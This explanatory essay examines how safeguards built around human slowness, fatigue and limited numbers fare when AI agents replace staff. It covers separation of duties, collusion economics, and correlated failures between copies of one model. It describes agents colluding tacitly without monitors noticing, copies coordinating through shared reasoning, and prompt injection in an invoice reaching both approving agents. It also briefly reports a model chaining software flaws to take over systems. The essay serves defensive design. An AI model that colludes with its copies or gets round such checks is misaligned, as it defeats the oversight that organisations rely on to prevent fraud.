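# Oversight safeguards that depend on human slowness, fatigue and limited numbers

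## Safeguards that work because people are slow, tired and few

A safeguard, or control, is a rule, check or arrangement meant to prevent, detect or limit harmful conduct. Banks, hospitals, software companies and government offices use thousands of them, such as passwords, second signatures, spending limits, audits and compulsory holidays. People designed nearly all of these for other people, and many work partly because those people type slowly, get bored, cannot easily find helpers and do not want to lose their jobs. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, now do some of the same work without the same limits. Some controls therefore fail, but others still work, and a few work better on agents than they did on staff.

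A login page shows the difference on a small scale. Suppose the password is four letters long and the page locks the account after ten wrong guesses. There are 26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976 possible passwords, so a guesser who knows nothing about the owner has about one chance in 45,700 of getting in before the account locks. Those odds are the same for a person and a computer. Without the lockout, a person typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days without sleep to try every password, and hardly anyone would bother. A program making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second, if the page can respond that fast.

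The lockout is a hard barrier, a protection that holds however much time, patience or labour the actor has. The page without a lockout offers only friction, which makes an act slow, tedious or costly but not impossible. It also relies on a hidden human assumption, a human limit that a safeguard needs in order to work but that its written rules do not mention. Nobody needed to write into the security policy that the guesser must be a human at a keyboard, because it was already true.

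### Protection by cost

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) advised designers to compare a mechanism's "work factor", the effort needed to get round it, with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which might be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal but would be a minor obstacle to a large computer trying a million passwords a second.

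Saltzer and Schroeder did not count the work factor among their eight main design principles. They borrowed it from analysts of physical security and warned that it applies only imperfectly to computers. One can estimate how long a safe will resist a drill, but many computer protections are logically impossible to defeat by systematic attack. The attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or search for an error in the implementation, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate how long either would take. That caveat matters more now than it did in 1975. A barrier that no amount of guessing can break may still depend on friction, in the form of the labour it takes to find the programmer's mistake.

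Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, applied the idea to law, with paper court files as one example. Court records are public, and some contain social security numbers and bank details. To find them, a stranger once had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for one bulky file after another and read through thousands of pages. This tedium protected people's privacy without a statute. The protection disappeared when courts put searchable records online, though no legislature had voted to remove it.

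Surden calls such obstacles "latent structural constraints", by-products of the current state of technology that happen to hold back unwanted conduct. He contrasts them with explicit constraints built on purpose, such as a fence or an encryption scheme. This distinction differs from the one between friction and hard barriers, since a garden fence is deliberate but only adds friction for anyone with a ladder. He also explains why latent constraints tend to disappear abruptly. A law deters by degrees, since a driver can weigh the fine against the chance of getting caught, but a structural constraint is closer to all or nothing. While the obstacle is large, almost nobody engages in the conduct, and once it shrinks, nothing else prevents it. Policymakers rarely anticipate this because they have little reason to ask what is preventing the conduct while the constraint still works.

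Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, calculated what it costs American police to follow one suspect by different methods. They counted an FBI agent's pay, about $50 an hour, and running costs such as petrol and service fees, but not the purchase price of equipment.

| Method | Labour needed | Cost per hour over one day | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
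| Covert pursuit in five cars | Five officers throughout | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper followed by one car | Two officers throughout, plus fitting and removal | $113 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the car | Four officer-hours in all, to fit and remove it | $10 | $240 |
| Location data from the cheapest phone company | None in the field | $1.25 | $30 |

Almost all of the cost is wages. The beeper saves some money by cutting the team from five to two, but those two still have to sit in a car for a month. The GPS device removes them, leaving $200 for fitting and removal and a $40 service fee. Over 28 days, the five cars cost about 770 times as much as the GPS device. *The Cost of Surveillance* (Soltani, 2014), a short summary of the work, gives the ratio for a single day, which is 28. Soltani concluded that cheap technology had "essentially eliminated" the implicit protection that expense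 used to provide.

Bankston and Soltani chose 28 days because police had tracked a car by GPS for that long in *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. Justice Alito wrote there that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule based on this idea. If a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and the law should step in. Beepers pass this test and GPS tracking fails it, which matches how the Court had treated each. This match is weak support for the rule, since they derived the threshold from those same cases, and they concede that ten is a somewhat arbitrary number. Their cost table is more persuasive than the rule, though it omits the cost of having people review the location data, which remained even when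 collecting the data had become nearly free.

### Agents and copies

In these older cases, a machine took over one laborious step and a person still decided what to do with the result. An AI agent takes over more of the steps. It is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it plans, acts and reacts to results by itself. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent by this loop, so a system that answers once and stops does not count as one. A copy is one of several agents running at once on the same model, possibly with different instructions.

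In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show what working with copies of an AI model is like. They tested a model that their employer, the AI company Anthropic, had released only to selected partners. They put a piece of software in an isolated container, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to read the code, run the program and test its hypotheses. They ran many copies in parallel and gave each a different file, so that the copies were less likely to find the same bug hundreds of times. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. The results included a flaw that had been in the code for 27 years.

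Reid and colleagues consulted representatives of online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, among others, and found that deliberately connected teams of agents were still rare as of mid-2026, with coding the main exception.

### Five human properties

Safeguards lean on five properties of the people they restrain.

Because people work slowly, a fraud or a break-in takes time to prepare, and someone may notice during that time. Carlini and colleagues report that their model took hours to write attack programs that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. But an agent still has to wait as long as anyone else for a laboratory result, a delivery or a reply from a person.

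People also have limited stamina, which protected the court files. Someone who has read 300 pages of another person's divorce file starts to skim, and most readers give up. A language model does not get bored, but it has a weakness a little like fatigue. Reid and colleagues note that models lose track of the task as the text they are working with grows longer. A thousand short runs, each by a fresh copy, therefore come much closer than one very long run to matching a person who never tired.

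Limited numbers matter because a large scheme needs helpers, who are hard to find and expensive. In the OpenBSD search, each additional "helper" cost less than $20.

Safeguards also rely on differences between individuals. Ten employees have different backgrounds and consciences, so one may refuse what another accepts, or spot what another missed. Copies of a model share its blind spots. Reid and colleagues point out that a single flaw in the specification can recur identically across a whole population of agents. This produces correlated failure, in which several parts of a system fail together because they share a cause. The precaution of giving each copy a different file also reflects this similarity between copies. Different instructions do make copies behave differently, but the size of the effect needs to be measured for each control.

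Finally, people can lose a salary, a professional licence or their liberty. In the standard economic account, which Surden describes, a law deters through its expected penalty. This is the chance of detection times the chance of conviction times the punishment. If the punishment means nothing to the actor, the product is zero and better detection adds no deterrence, though it may still help to stop the act. Dismissal and liability do not apply to an agent, as Reid and colleagues observe, and its identity may last only as long as the task. They want an identifiable party to answer for each agent, and the law can punish a company, but whoever fears that punishment was probably not watching when the agent acted.

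### The watched and the watcher

The limits described so far belong to the people being overseen. Supervisors, auditors and reviewers are also slow, tired and few, but in their case these limits weaken oversight. When a firm replaces its clerks with AI agents, it usually keeps the people who oversaw the clerks.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome, and approval becomes largely a formality when these are missing. Having too much to review can leave reviewers without enough time even when they keep their authority, a condition known as oversight saturation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that intervening afterwards with emergency switches or rollbacks might not work on agents, and the clearest case is an irreversible action.

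The two kinds of failure need different repairs. A login page that fails because an attacker can guess passwords quickly needs a lockout, which works without any action from a supervisor. An approval step that fails because one manager receives thousands of requests a day needs fewer requests or more capable reviewing.

### The substitution test

A reviewer can test any control by identifying the human property it relies on, replacing that property's value with an agent's, and checking whether the control still works. The login page without a lockout relies on guessers being slow and getting tired, so it loses that protection when the guesser is an agent. With a lockout, the odds of guessing the password to any one account don't depend on the guesser's speed or stamina.

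Surden ended his essay with three questions that anticipate the substitution test. He asked what a new technology makes easier, what unwanted behaviour the earlier difficulty was holding back, and what other mechanism could take over without losing the technology's useful effects. The test starts from the control rather than the technology, which is more practical for an organisation that has listed its controls but not the difficulties it tacitly depends on. Surden's last question is still worth asking after the test, because friction also blocks useful work. The slow records office obstructed historians as well as snoops, and an organisation that restored every old delay would lose most of the benefits it wanted from agents.

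The test can also come out in a control's favour. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that mandatory waits for authorisation constrain the fastest actors most, because the wait takes up a larger share of their total time. A one-day wait for sign-off is a tenth of the total for a person whose project takes nine days of work, but 96 per cent for an agent that does the work in an hour. The wait has this effect only if agents cannot bypass it. The same paper identifies machine-speed financial transfers, and changes to cloud systems by anyone holding the right credentials, as purely digital routes with no independent physical gate, and it recommends physical keys and authorisation by several people. Even a well-enforced delay only postpones harm if the person responsible for sign-off approves every request.

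Knowing what value to substitute is harder, because it keeps changing. Carlini and colleagues gave two generations of Anthropic's models the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser, in a test setup without the browser's outer layers of defence. The older model, Opus 4.6, turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. The newer one did so 181 times. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. An organisation that tested its controls in March 2026 would have needed to test them again in April.

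### Two statements of the problem from 2026

Carlini and colleagues draw the distinction between friction and hard barriers most directly, using attacks on Linux. Their model found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely, because the kernel's layered defences held. But when it started from an ordinary user account on the machine, it took complete control in nearly a dozen cases by chaining two to four flaws together.

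They concluded from this that defences which make an attack "tedious, rather than impossible" may need re-examination, because models run at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. Protections that work mainly by adding friction may become considerably weaker. They wrote that hard barriers remain important and gave the example of address randomisation, which places the kernel's code and data at unpredictable locations in memory, so that an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know which addresses to target.

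Address randomisation is an awkward example, because some of the successful chains in the same article begin by getting round it. The model learned the randomised locations through a second flaw that let it read memory, rather than by guessing. An attack on another operating system, FreeBSD, went much the same way. It required a value with about four billion possibilities, and instead of trying them all, the model found that the server would give anyone who asked nearly everything needed to compute it. In both cases the model got past a barrier to guessing by discovering something else, which is the indirect route that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. Such a barrier is still worth having because it forces the attacker to find one more flaw, but finding one takes much less effort than it used to.

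This evidence concerns software, where an attack either works or does not. An accounts department is different, and a report by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, better describes the situation in organisations. It divides practices for governing imperfect people into two groups. Some extend to AI agents without reinvention: giving each role only the permissions it needs, separating duties, keeping audit trails, and checking suppliers and counterparties. Others rest on assumptions that fail when an agent replaces a person. Agents act faster than people can intervene, many instances can share the same flaw, and threats of dismissal or liability do not deter them. Communication between agents can also drift into forms that people cannot read. Reid and colleagues think organisations need new scientific and infrastructural approaches where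 these assumptions fail.

That division is a sensible first sorting, but the two lists overlap more than it suggests. Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive task so that no single actor can complete it. It carries over as a rule about permissions, because software can stop one account from both requesting and approving a payment. Among employees, though, the rule prevents fraud largely because the second person is someone else, who might refuse or tell the boss. A firm can give both accounts to copies of one model without violating the rule, but then the payment is requested and approved by identical instances, which are on the list of things that break.

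## Separation of duties and the difficulty of recruiting an accomplice

In an accounts department, separation of duties usually means that the clerk who enters a payment cannot also approve it. Suppose a building firm receives an invoice for $100,000. One clerk types in the supplier's name, bank account and amount. The payment system holds the entry until a second clerk has compared it with the order and the delivery note and approved it. If the first clerk invents a supplier and enters her brother's bank account, the second clerk still has to approve the payment. Unless he is careless, she needs him to agree to the theft.

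In *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office tells federal managers to have different people approve a transaction, hold the money or goods, and record the transaction in the accounts. This separation of duties is less strict than the two-person rule, which requires two people to authorise the same step, as when a bank needs two officers to open a vault. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers both.

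Neither rule stops two people who have agreed to steal. NIST describes separation of duties as reducing the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", and GAO concedes that managers cannot absolutely prevent abuse this way, because employees may act together. The control assumes that they seldom will. Most organisations leave that assumption unwritten, but the Missouri Office of Administration states in *Separation of Duties* that collusion is "much less likely than one person engaging alone in inappropriate behavior".

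### The risk of asking

A clerk who wants an accomplice has to guess which colleague would be willing, without asking around. She then has to pay him and trust him for years, since he can demand more money or confess to save himself, and no court will enforce their agreement. But the biggest risk comes when she first asks him, because he may go straight to the manager, and she can be fired for asking even if no money ever moves.

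Suppose the fraud would bring in $100,000, the colleague wants $30,000 for his approval, and the clerk would lose $500,000 in future wages, pension and legal penalties if he reported her. Let p be the chance that he does. If he otherwise accepts and the fraud succeeds, asking him pays on average only when

(1 − p) × $70,000 > p × $500,000

This gives p < 70,000 / 570,000, or about 12 per cent. If one colleague in eight would report the offer and the clerk cannot tell which one, she is better off not asking.

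These assumptions favour her. Some colleagues would refuse and keep quiet about it. If half of them did, fewer approaches would end in a payment, and the break-even chance of a report would fall to about 6 per cent. If instead everyone either accepts or reports, but an accomplice has a 5 per cent chance of giving her away later, at the same cost of $500,000, the break-even chance is a little under 8 per cent.

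If discovery would also cost the colleague $500,000, a $30,000 bribe is worth taking only if he thinks the chance of discovery is below about 6 per cent. A bigger bribe might persuade him, but it would reduce her share. If they split the money evenly, the chance of discovery at which she breaks even drops from 12 per cent to 9.

The amounts are invented, and few embezzlers make such calculations, but this one explains how a control with such a well-known gap can work. Most of the protection comes from the $500,000 and the clerk's uncertainty about her colleague.

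### Tirole's supervisor

Tirole studied the same bargain from the employer's side in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986). In his example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The employer sees only that the parts arrive, while a supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty.

If the employer can monitor every payment between the supervisor and the worker, the easy solution is to pay the supervisor a fixed wage and pay the worker less when the supervisor reports more faults. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying. But once the worker can reward the supervisor secretly, the two do best if the supervisor reports few faults and they share the pay the worker would have lost. The employer then learns nothing from the reports, and in this example has no reason to hire a supervisor. Tirole called this result extreme. An employer who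 also sees another sign of quality, such as customer complaints, can tie the supervisor's pay to it.

Tirole argued that secret rewards are seldom paid in cash, because cash can be used as evidence. Workers can repay a lenient foreman by not striking. A defence contractor can hire the official who used to oversee it and cite the official's talent as the reason. Since the parties cannot enforce such understandings in court, they rely mostly on repeated dealings with each other. A sense of honour can partly substitute for repeated dealings when the relationship is short.

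This led Tirole to an argument against long working relationships, which economists had mostly praised for improving information and trust. The longer two people work together, the more easily they can keep a corrupt bargain. He saw this as one reason organisations move supervisors between jobs and pay for outside auditors and consultants, who will have left before anyone can return a favour. NIST's text on dual authorisation also suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion.

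Later economists worked out how much an employer must pay to keep a supervisor honest. A collusion-proof contract sets the reward for reporting high enough that the worker cannot profitably outbid the employer. Suppose a report would cost the worker $100,000. He would pay up to that much for silence, but a bribe is worth less to the supervisor than it costs the worker, because it has to be secret and may take the form of an awkward favour. If each dollar the worker spends is worth only 60 cents to the supervisor, a $60,000 reward is enough. If the bribe lost no value, the employer would have to offer the full $100,000.

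*Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) traces those losses, which earlier models had assumed, to the parties' attitudes to risk and the size of the stakes. In Tirole's model the supervisor dislikes risk, so the employer faces a trade-off. Paying the supervisor according to his reports protects against bribery, but it also makes his income uncertain, and he wants compensation for that.

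In Tirole's model, the supervisor inspects the parts and then lies about them. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a supervisor who takes money to stop inspecting. In the building firm, that would be a second clerk who is paid to approve invoices without opening them. A manager would struggle to prove corruption, because the clerk's behavior would look just like laziness.

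Theorists disagree about how much discretion supervisors should have. Tirole expected organisations to guard against collusion with impersonal rules that leave supervisors few decisions to sell. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent collusion with their workers, provided the two sides have different information. People who hide things from each other find it hard to agree on terms. Copies of one AI model with the same instructions have much less to hide from each other, so this protection is likely to be weaker among them.

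### Half of investigated frauds involve several people

None of this matters much if employees find accomplices easily, and the largest survey of workplace fraud can give the impression that they do. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. In 2025 the ACFE asked examiners to describe the largest fraud by an insider that each had investigated since January 2024. It counted a case only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud.

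| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Collusion occurred in 49 per cent of these frauds, which is hard to reconcile with Missouri's "much less likely". A sceptic could say that people collude whenever they need to, so separation of duties was never a strong control and little is lost if agents weaken it.

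The 49 per cent covers much more than collusion between employees, though. Only 48 per cent of the accomplices were other employees, while 29 per cent were vendors and 11 per cent were customers. Corruption featured in 45 per cent of all cases, and a bribe takes two people however the office divides its work. The regional figures fit the idea that corruption accounts for some of the collusion. Southern Asia was among the regions where collusion was most common, and 67 per cent of its cases involved corruption. In the United States and Canada, where collusion was among the least common, the figure was 33 per cent. Examiners also named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in a third of all cases, and in some of those there may have been no second employee checking the thief's work.

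The survey's main weakness is that it contains only frauds that someone detected and investigated. For example, 100 clerks in firms without separation of duties might steal alone. In firms that do separate duties, 1,000 clerks might consider stealing, of whom 900 give up because they are afraid to ask anyone for help and 100 find a partner. An investigator who caught every thief would record 100 solo frauds and 100 joint ones, a collusion rate of 50 per cent, even though separating duties prevented nine in ten of the thefts that clerks considered in those firms.

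If only 100 clerks in the second group had considered stealing, and all of them had found partners, the investigator's files would look the same, but the control would have stopped no thefts.

ACFE's figures are compatible with either explanation. A survey of completed investigations cannot include people who considered fraud and gave up. The better separation of duties works against people acting alone, the larger the share of the remaining frauds that involve collusion. Undetected frauds could bias the figure in either direction, since a group can hide more than an individual can but also has more members who might talk, and tips expose more frauds than any other method.

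The median loss for frauds with three or more perpetrators is almost six times the median for those with one. ACFE suggests that groups are better at getting around controls, which is plausible, but a large scheme may simply need more people. The losses also overlap a good deal. A quarter of the solo frauds cost $250,000 or more, and a quarter of those with three or more perpetrators cost $65,000 or less.

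Determined thieves do find accomplices, often enough that no firm should rely on separation of duties alone. But the survey cannot show how likely a clerk who wants an accomplice is to find one, and nobody can call the control weak without knowing that.

### When agents fill both roles

If the building firm replaces both clerks with AI agents, several terms in the clerk's calculation change. The table holds the fraud at $100,000 and varies the bribe and the loss.

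| Bribe | Loss if reported | Asking pays if the chance of a report is below |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $500,000 | 12% |
| None | $500,000 | 17% |
| $30,000 | $50,000 | 58% |
| None | $50,000 | 67% |
| None | None | 100% |

Asking someone to be an accomplice is worthwhile only if the chance of being reported is below a certain limit. An agent does not need a bribe, but removing the bribe only raises that limit from 12 to 17 per cent. The penalty matters far more, and an agent has no wages, pension or liberty to lose. With neither a bribe nor a penalty, asking is worthwhile unless a report is certain.

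The last row means only that the threat that restrained the clerk does not restrain whatever is driving the agent. It does not mean that an agent would calculate in this way or want the money. An agent might attempt a fraudulent payment because someone had tampered with its instructions, or because the payment appeared to complete its task.

The chance of a report is harder to predict. The clerk can infer almost nothing about her colleague's honesty from her own dishonesty. Two copies of one model are prone to correlated failure, since whatever led the first to propose the fraud may well lead the second to accept it. A model might therefore report 95 of every 100 improper requests in testing and still report very few of those its own copies make, because copies make such requests mostly in situations where the model's judgement has already failed.

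On the other hand, a firm can watch its agents more closely than its clerks. It can record every message between agents and send copies to a third party, but it can't record every private conversation between clerks. A clerk who refuses an offer to collude may not report it, whereas a complete log of agents' messages preserves the offer whatever the second agent does.

The log helps only if someone recognises the offer. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) reports experiments in which agents found willing partners through clues in ordinary conversation, often without monitors noticing. Reid and colleagues distinguish explicit collusion, where agents discuss their strategy openly, from tacit collusion, where they coordinate by observing each other's actions. Tacit collusion involves no approach to a partner, so there is no offer to find in the log or for anyone to report.

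Rotation also loses most of its value when a firm replaces one copy of a model with another. Tirole's remedy works because the new supervisor is a stranger who owes the worker nothing. Agents that keep no memory between tasks lack the long relationships that worried him, but copies may not need a shared history to cooperate.

Replacing two clerks with two AI agents can also make fraud easier for outsiders. A supplier who wanted to corrupt both clerks would have to approach each of them and risk exposure each time. But two agents may read the same invoice, and instructions hidden in its text, a technique called prompt injection, would then reach both at once.

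The most serious case is one person controlling both agents. Suppose the accounts manager writes the instructions for both the agent that enters payments and the agent that approves them. She still stands to lose $500,000 if someone discovers the fraud, but she no longer has to reveal her plan to a colleague. GAO calls this kind of abuse management override. It says separation of duties reduces the abuse but cannot eliminate it because employees may collude, which this manager does not need to do.

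The firm can restore the old protection by putting different people in charge of the two agents, so that neither person can change the instructions or permissions of the other's agent. A dishonest manager then has to recruit a human accomplice again. NIST already applies this principle to security staff, saying that those who administer access controls should not also administer audits.

Agents can help offices that have too few staff to separate duties. GAO allows managers in such offices to use alternative controls, but a charity with three employees could now have one agent enter payments and another approve them at little extra cost. To protect the charity, the two agents must at least have different permissions.

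### One credential for both roles

Separation of duties fails most simply when a firm gives one agent the credentials for both entering and approving payments. That agent can then complete a fraud alone. So can either of two agents that share an account with both permissions. The payment system records an entry and an approval, and the policy manual may still describe two roles.

Telling an agent to seek approval is less effective than taking the permission away. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, instructed three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had them rule on a set of test cases. The models allowed most of the dangerous operations. Jing then tested a system that splits the work between a planner, a gate that rules on each action, an executor and an auditor, with permissions enforced outside the model. This system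 blocked far more attacks, but it also blocked some legitimate work. Much of the final improvement came from a sandbox, an isolated area of the operating system.

Jing's first version checked the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an agent could get approval and then swap the file. It also let an agent use the same approval twice. Jing fixed both flaws by tying each approval to the exact contents of the file and making it valid only once. The second clerk's approval in the building firm should likewise cover one payment of one amount to one bank account, and lapse if anyone changes a digit.

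Jing's experiment is good evidence for enforcing permissions outside the model, but it did not test collusion between agents, so it leaves open whether an approving agent would resist a requesting agent that tried to persuade it. Jing also cites an industry warning that separation of duties becomes self-approval when agents can route requests through one another.

Existing standards cover part of this problem. NIST's rule of least privilege, which allows each user only the access that a task requires, already applies to computer processes acting on a user's behalf, and so to AI agents. Its rule on separation of duties is looser because it allows functions to be divided among "different individuals or roles". A firm that gave one model two roles could argue that it complies. The rule on dual authorisation requires two authorised individuals, and it would be harder to argue that two copies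 of a model count as two individuals.

A control that compares two approvals must also identify who gave them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, proposes a project on giving agents their own identities. Access systems could then tell agents from people and set permissions for each agent. The draft also covers linking an agent to the person who delegated the work to it, and recording its actions under its own name. It leaves many questions open, including whether an agent's identity should outlast a single task and what information that identity should contain. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

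Mistakes in handing over work do more harm when agents have separate permissions. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), which introduces a test of office agents with isolated roles, warns that an agent that sends work to the wrong place or loses information while passing it on can cause missed approvals and incorrect records. A firm that splits one agent's job in two has to check the handover as well as the permissions.

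For payments, an agent's identity should include the model it runs on and the person who controls its instructions. The payment system could then reject an approval if the same person controls both the agent requesting the payment and the agent approving it, and send the payment to a human clerk if both agents run on the same model. If the system compared only account names, it would accept the approval in either case.

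## A second check by a copy of the same model

Suppose the building firm replaces both clerks with copies of one model, with separate permissions and a different person in charge of each. The second check may still add very little, because a forged invoice that gets past the copy entering the payment may also get past the copy approving it.

### What a second check adds

Say that each copy, working alone, misses 1 per cent of forged invoices. Multiplying the two figures suggests that only 1 forgery in 10,000 gets past both. That is valid only if the failures are independent, so that the second copy is no more likely to miss an invoice because the first one did. In general, when two checks each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is

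p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where r is the correlation between their failures. With independent failures r is 0, and only p² remains. If the checks always fail together, r is 1 and the formula reduces to p, the failure rate of one check alone.

| Correlation (r) | Chance that the second copy misses what the first missed | Forged invoices that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 2% | about 1 in 5,000 |
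| 0.1 | 11% | about 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | about 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Even a weak correlation between the copies' errors, r = 0.1, lets through eleven times as many forgeries as independent checks would. More accurate checkers lose even more of the benefit expected from a second check. If each copy missed only 1 forged invoice in 1,000, the same correlation would multiply joint failures by about 100.

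### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped that versions written independently would fail independently, and they assumed this when calculating reliability.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Each of 27 students at two universities wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and was then run on a million more. Six programs never failed, and only four failed more than one test in a thousand.

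If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so the students had not simply picked up the same bad habits from the same teachers. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds. One explanation that Knight and Leveson considered is that some parts of any problem are harder, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places. They concluded that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

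Two human clerks' errors are also correlated, because some of the same invoices confuse them both. A fair comparison would therefore set two copies of a model against two such clerks.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. That excess was smaller than the students', but many of the agents' programs had identical failures. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 pairs they form, both programs failed on exactly the same tests, giving a correlation of 1. In most of these 121 pairs, the two programs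 came from different agent systems. The most common mistake was to use the circle passing through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. The gain came mostly from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst trio failed 419. But voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the programs in a trio make.

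### Mistakes that language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found similar overlap in multiple-choice tests. In one set of results covering 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. Some extra overlap is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But a firm that relies on agreement between models has the same problem whatever causes the overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on legal questions 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. For nearly every question, at least one of the 15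 models answered correctly, but the others often outvoted it.

These results compare different models. For copies, the closest evidence comes from *Verification Mirage (2026)*, in which six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model judged the same set of answers in a fresh session, without being told which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how hard each error was to spot, the study found that all six models had higher odds of accepting their own errors than other models' errors, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. At those odds, a judge that accepts 20 per cent of other models' wrong answers would accept about 37 to 68 per cent of its own.

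A fresh session therefore does not make the second copy independent of the first. It removes the earlier conversation, where the first copy's own reasoning may have led it to an error, but the second copy can still make the same error.

The bias also extends to other models' work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine models to mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. They measured similarity as the agreement between two models' answers beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' actual accuracy. One large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model above a more accurate model from another company.

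### Shared error and shared purpose

In all of these studies the checker is mistaken. It could also recognise that an invoice is forged and approve the payment anyway, because it favours the same outcome as the copy that entered the payment. The formula covers both shared error and shared purpose, since it counts joint failures whatever their cause, but a firm has to test for them differently. To measure shared error, it can plant forged invoices and count how many get past both copies. This would not reveal a shared purpose, because the auditors planted the forgery and the approving copy has no other copy to protect. For that, the firm would need to test how the approving copy treats a fraud that another copy is knowingly attempting.

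Copies that share a purpose might cooperate without the risk of recruiting an accomplice. They run on the same model, so a disposition in one is present in all of them. If we also assume that similar agents in similar situations will choose alike, each copy could predict what the other will do from its own inclination, without having to ask.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality in his *Scientific American* column in 1983. Two players choose, without talking, whether to cooperate or betray each other. Each player gains more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason identically can rule out making different choices, and so should cooperate. When he tried a similar game on 20 friends, 14 chose betrayal. Copies of a model would have better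 grounds for believing that they reason identically than people do, since people can never be sure of this.

Carl Shulman applied a related idea to software copies of human brains in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. His argument relies on that competitive pressure, so it does not follow that copies of a language model, which nobody selected for loyalty to one another, would behave the same way.

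The argument is also open to doubt because the disposition that the copies share may be honesty. Honesty gives little protection against instructions hidden in the invoice, since both copies read them. But if the first copy's own manager told it to steal, the second copy has not received that instruction and may well refuse to approve the theft.

Roles also matter, because an agent told to look for fraud is in a different situation from one told to get invoices paid. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that designers can avoid collusion among AI systems by using systems that differ, limiting what they can tell each other and giving them competing tasks. This is a good answer to the claim that AI systems will inevitably collude. It is less reassuring when a firm has two copies of one model read the same documents, because the firm has given up the differences that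 Drexler's argument relies on.

### How alike copies behave in groups

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity (2026)* describes an experiment that bears on whether similar agents choose alike. Each group had nine agents running on the same model, and each agent chose to send a request to resource A, send it to resource B, or wait. A group completed all eight jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. In every version, the agents in a group shared a record of past successes. When the experimenters also showed all nine agents the same number, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to A and completed six jobs, as groups shown no number did. The other seven groups sent two requests or fewer to A and did worse. When the experimenters redistributed the same numbers so that each agent in a group saw a different one, nine groups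 completed all eight jobs.

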